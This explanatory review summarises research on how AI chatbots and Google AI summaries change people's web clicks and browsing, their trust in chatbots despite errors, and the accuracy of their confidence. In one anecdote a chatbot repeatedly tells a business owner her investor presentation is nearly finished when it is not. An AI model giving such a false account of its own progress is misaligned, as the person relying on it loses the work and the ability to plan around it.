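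People visit other websites after using a chatbot, but they seldom get there through its links. Over ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to an outside site from it, compared with 10% for Google. People might open the next website to check the chatbot's answer or for another reason, such as shopping.

### AI summaries and clicks on search pages

Even people who never open a chatbot can change how they search, because AI summaries appear without their asking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* covers a month of browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

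These differences remained when the researchers adjusted for query length, query wording and differences between people. But Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it may choose the ones that a short answer can settle. The researchers collected the result pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a preliminary paper from April, reports a field experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension and searched as usual for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to see Google's normal pages, the same pages with the AI summaries removed, or Google's chatbot-style AI Mode. When the extension removed a summary, it moved the links up to fill the space. Over 95% of the people who saw normal pages or pages without summaries said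 they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

| Clicks to outside websites per search | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Summaries appeared on about 42% of all searches and reduced clicks on those searches by about 38%. They also raised the share of those searches with no click to an outside website from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on other searches, where the extension had no summary to remove.

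The experiment also helps interpret the March 2025 figures. With the summaries hidden, people clicked nearly as often on searches that would have had one (0.61) as on searches that wouldn't (0.66). In this sample, then, most of the difference in clicking came from the summary itself and little from the type of question.

Removing the summary raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 in searches where it appeared at the top of the page, but made no difference where it appeared lower down. This comparison is less certain because Google decides where to place each summary. People who were more comfortable with AI tools before the experiment lost more clicks to the summaries. People with more trust in AI-generated information may also have lost more, but that difference could be due to chance.

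After two weeks, the groups with and without summaries were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easy to find. They also reported similar trust in AI-generated information, so seeing fewer AI answers did not detectably change it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors away from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. That conclusion is fair for satisfaction, but they didn't measure whether people got correct answers or how long it took to find them.

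A search can also succeed without a click, when the results page itself tells people what they needed. Search companies call this "good abandonment." *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test in which a measure based on clicks got worse while predicted good abandonment improved. But the logs don't show whether people end up with accurate beliefs, because someone who leaves with a wrong answer they find convincing looks the same as someone who leaves with a right one.

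The AI Mode group clicked even less, at 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for all searches on normal Google pages. They were also less satisfied, rating their search experience about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups. Many left the study or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode, so the people who remained probably disliked it less than average. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. The results show how people react when someone replaces their search engine with a chatbot, which is different from choosing to use one.

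### How people can click less and browse more

People can click less often on each search page and still visit more websites overall. Suppose someone makes 20 searches in a week and opens 12 websites, all from those searches. After AI summaries appear in the search results, they open eight websites from the same number of searches. They also start planning a holiday with a chatbot, and visit ten other websites by typing in addresses or following links outside the search pages. Their clicks per search have fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, but the number of websites they visit has risen from 12 to 18.

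Gholami and colleagues suggest that people may spend the time they save with AI on other websites. In their Chrome data, periods of search without a chatbot covered 17.2 websites when an AI summary appeared at some point and 12.1 when none did. They acknowledge that complex tasks could also explain the pattern, by leading people to use chatbots, triggering AI summaries and requiring more websites.

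The second explanation seems at least as likely. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people made about the same number of searches with and without summaries, so there was no sign that the summaries freed them to search for more. But the experiment counted only clicks from Google, so people may still have visited more websites in other ways. A randomised study that counted every website people visited could settle this.

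AI tools can also spread a population's attention more widely without broadening what each person sees, so individuals may still hear only one side. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 *Washington Post* readers in autumn 2024 and concludes that showing some of them AI answers above the newspaper's own search results made readers' collective attention more diverse. Shi and colleagues likewise found that visits from ChatGPT were spread over more websites than visits from Google when they pooled all households. Within a single household, however, visits from ChatGPT were no more varied than visits from Google, and they were less varied among households that followed many links from both.

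### Weighing gains against errors

Browsing records can't show why people keep using a tool that has misled them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) reports what 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore said about their use. The researchers, most of them at Google or the consultancy Gemic, collected video diaries and visited people at home or at work between April and July 2025. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

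Beacock and colleagues found that people quickly became enthusiastic about the chatbot because it let them do things they had thought beyond them, and that later errors did little to reduce their use. This differs from an influential theory from the 1980s, which holds that people build trust in a machine in stages, as it succeeds at one task after another, and withdraw that trust when it fails. Reliance was also high from the start in experiments by Jones and colleagues, who followed people over five conversations.

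One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation, and it repeatedly said the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

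Beacock and colleagues argue that people like these are weighing the chatbot's benefits against the consequences of an error. This can be reasonable. If a chatbot saves ten minutes on every question, but one answer in twenty is wrong and takes an hour to correct, errors take up an average of three minutes per question, so the chatbot still saves seven minutes per question overall.

People can weigh a chatbot's errors against its benefits only if they know about the errors. They leave out any mistake they never discover, however much harm it does. One participant, a lawyer in Germany, said that chatbots present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The gains may be easier to notice than the losses, and the researchers caution that some of the gains may also be illusory.

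People with unstable lives and little support used chatbots for more sensitive matters, such as grief or relationships, and reported the largest gains. People with little confidence in their own judgement deferred to the chatbot more. One woman kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed that anything it wrote would be better than her own attempt. Some of the people most likely to accept a chatbot's errors may therefore also be among those most harmed by them.

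The researchers interviewed only people who still used chatbots daily. This excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake, so the interviews may understate how much errors matter. Participants also described their past use from memory. And people can keep using a chatbot without believing it. The medical student, for example, could go on asking for investment advice and check every figure. The interviews are stronger evidence that some people keep using chatbots after errors than that errors don't make them more careful.

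### Confidence during long tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems with known answers, so they could measure whether the novices' confidence was justified. The novices worked on them for up to 13 hours and regularly recorded their best answer and how confident they were.

Participants working with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those in the control condition could use ordinary internet search and other sources but no language models, and they used Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between the two conditions over two months, and the other 47 worked in only one.

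People with AI were more confident than people with only web search every time researchers asked. Both groups were overconfident, but the AI group was less so. When people said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45% with AI and 35% with only web search.

The gap between people's confidence and their scores also shrinks when a tool raises the scores of those who feel certain, so better calibration doesn't mean that people with AI were better at recognising their own mistakes. The study also covered only hours of work on a single problem, so it doesn't show whether months of using chatbots would make people's confidence more accurate.
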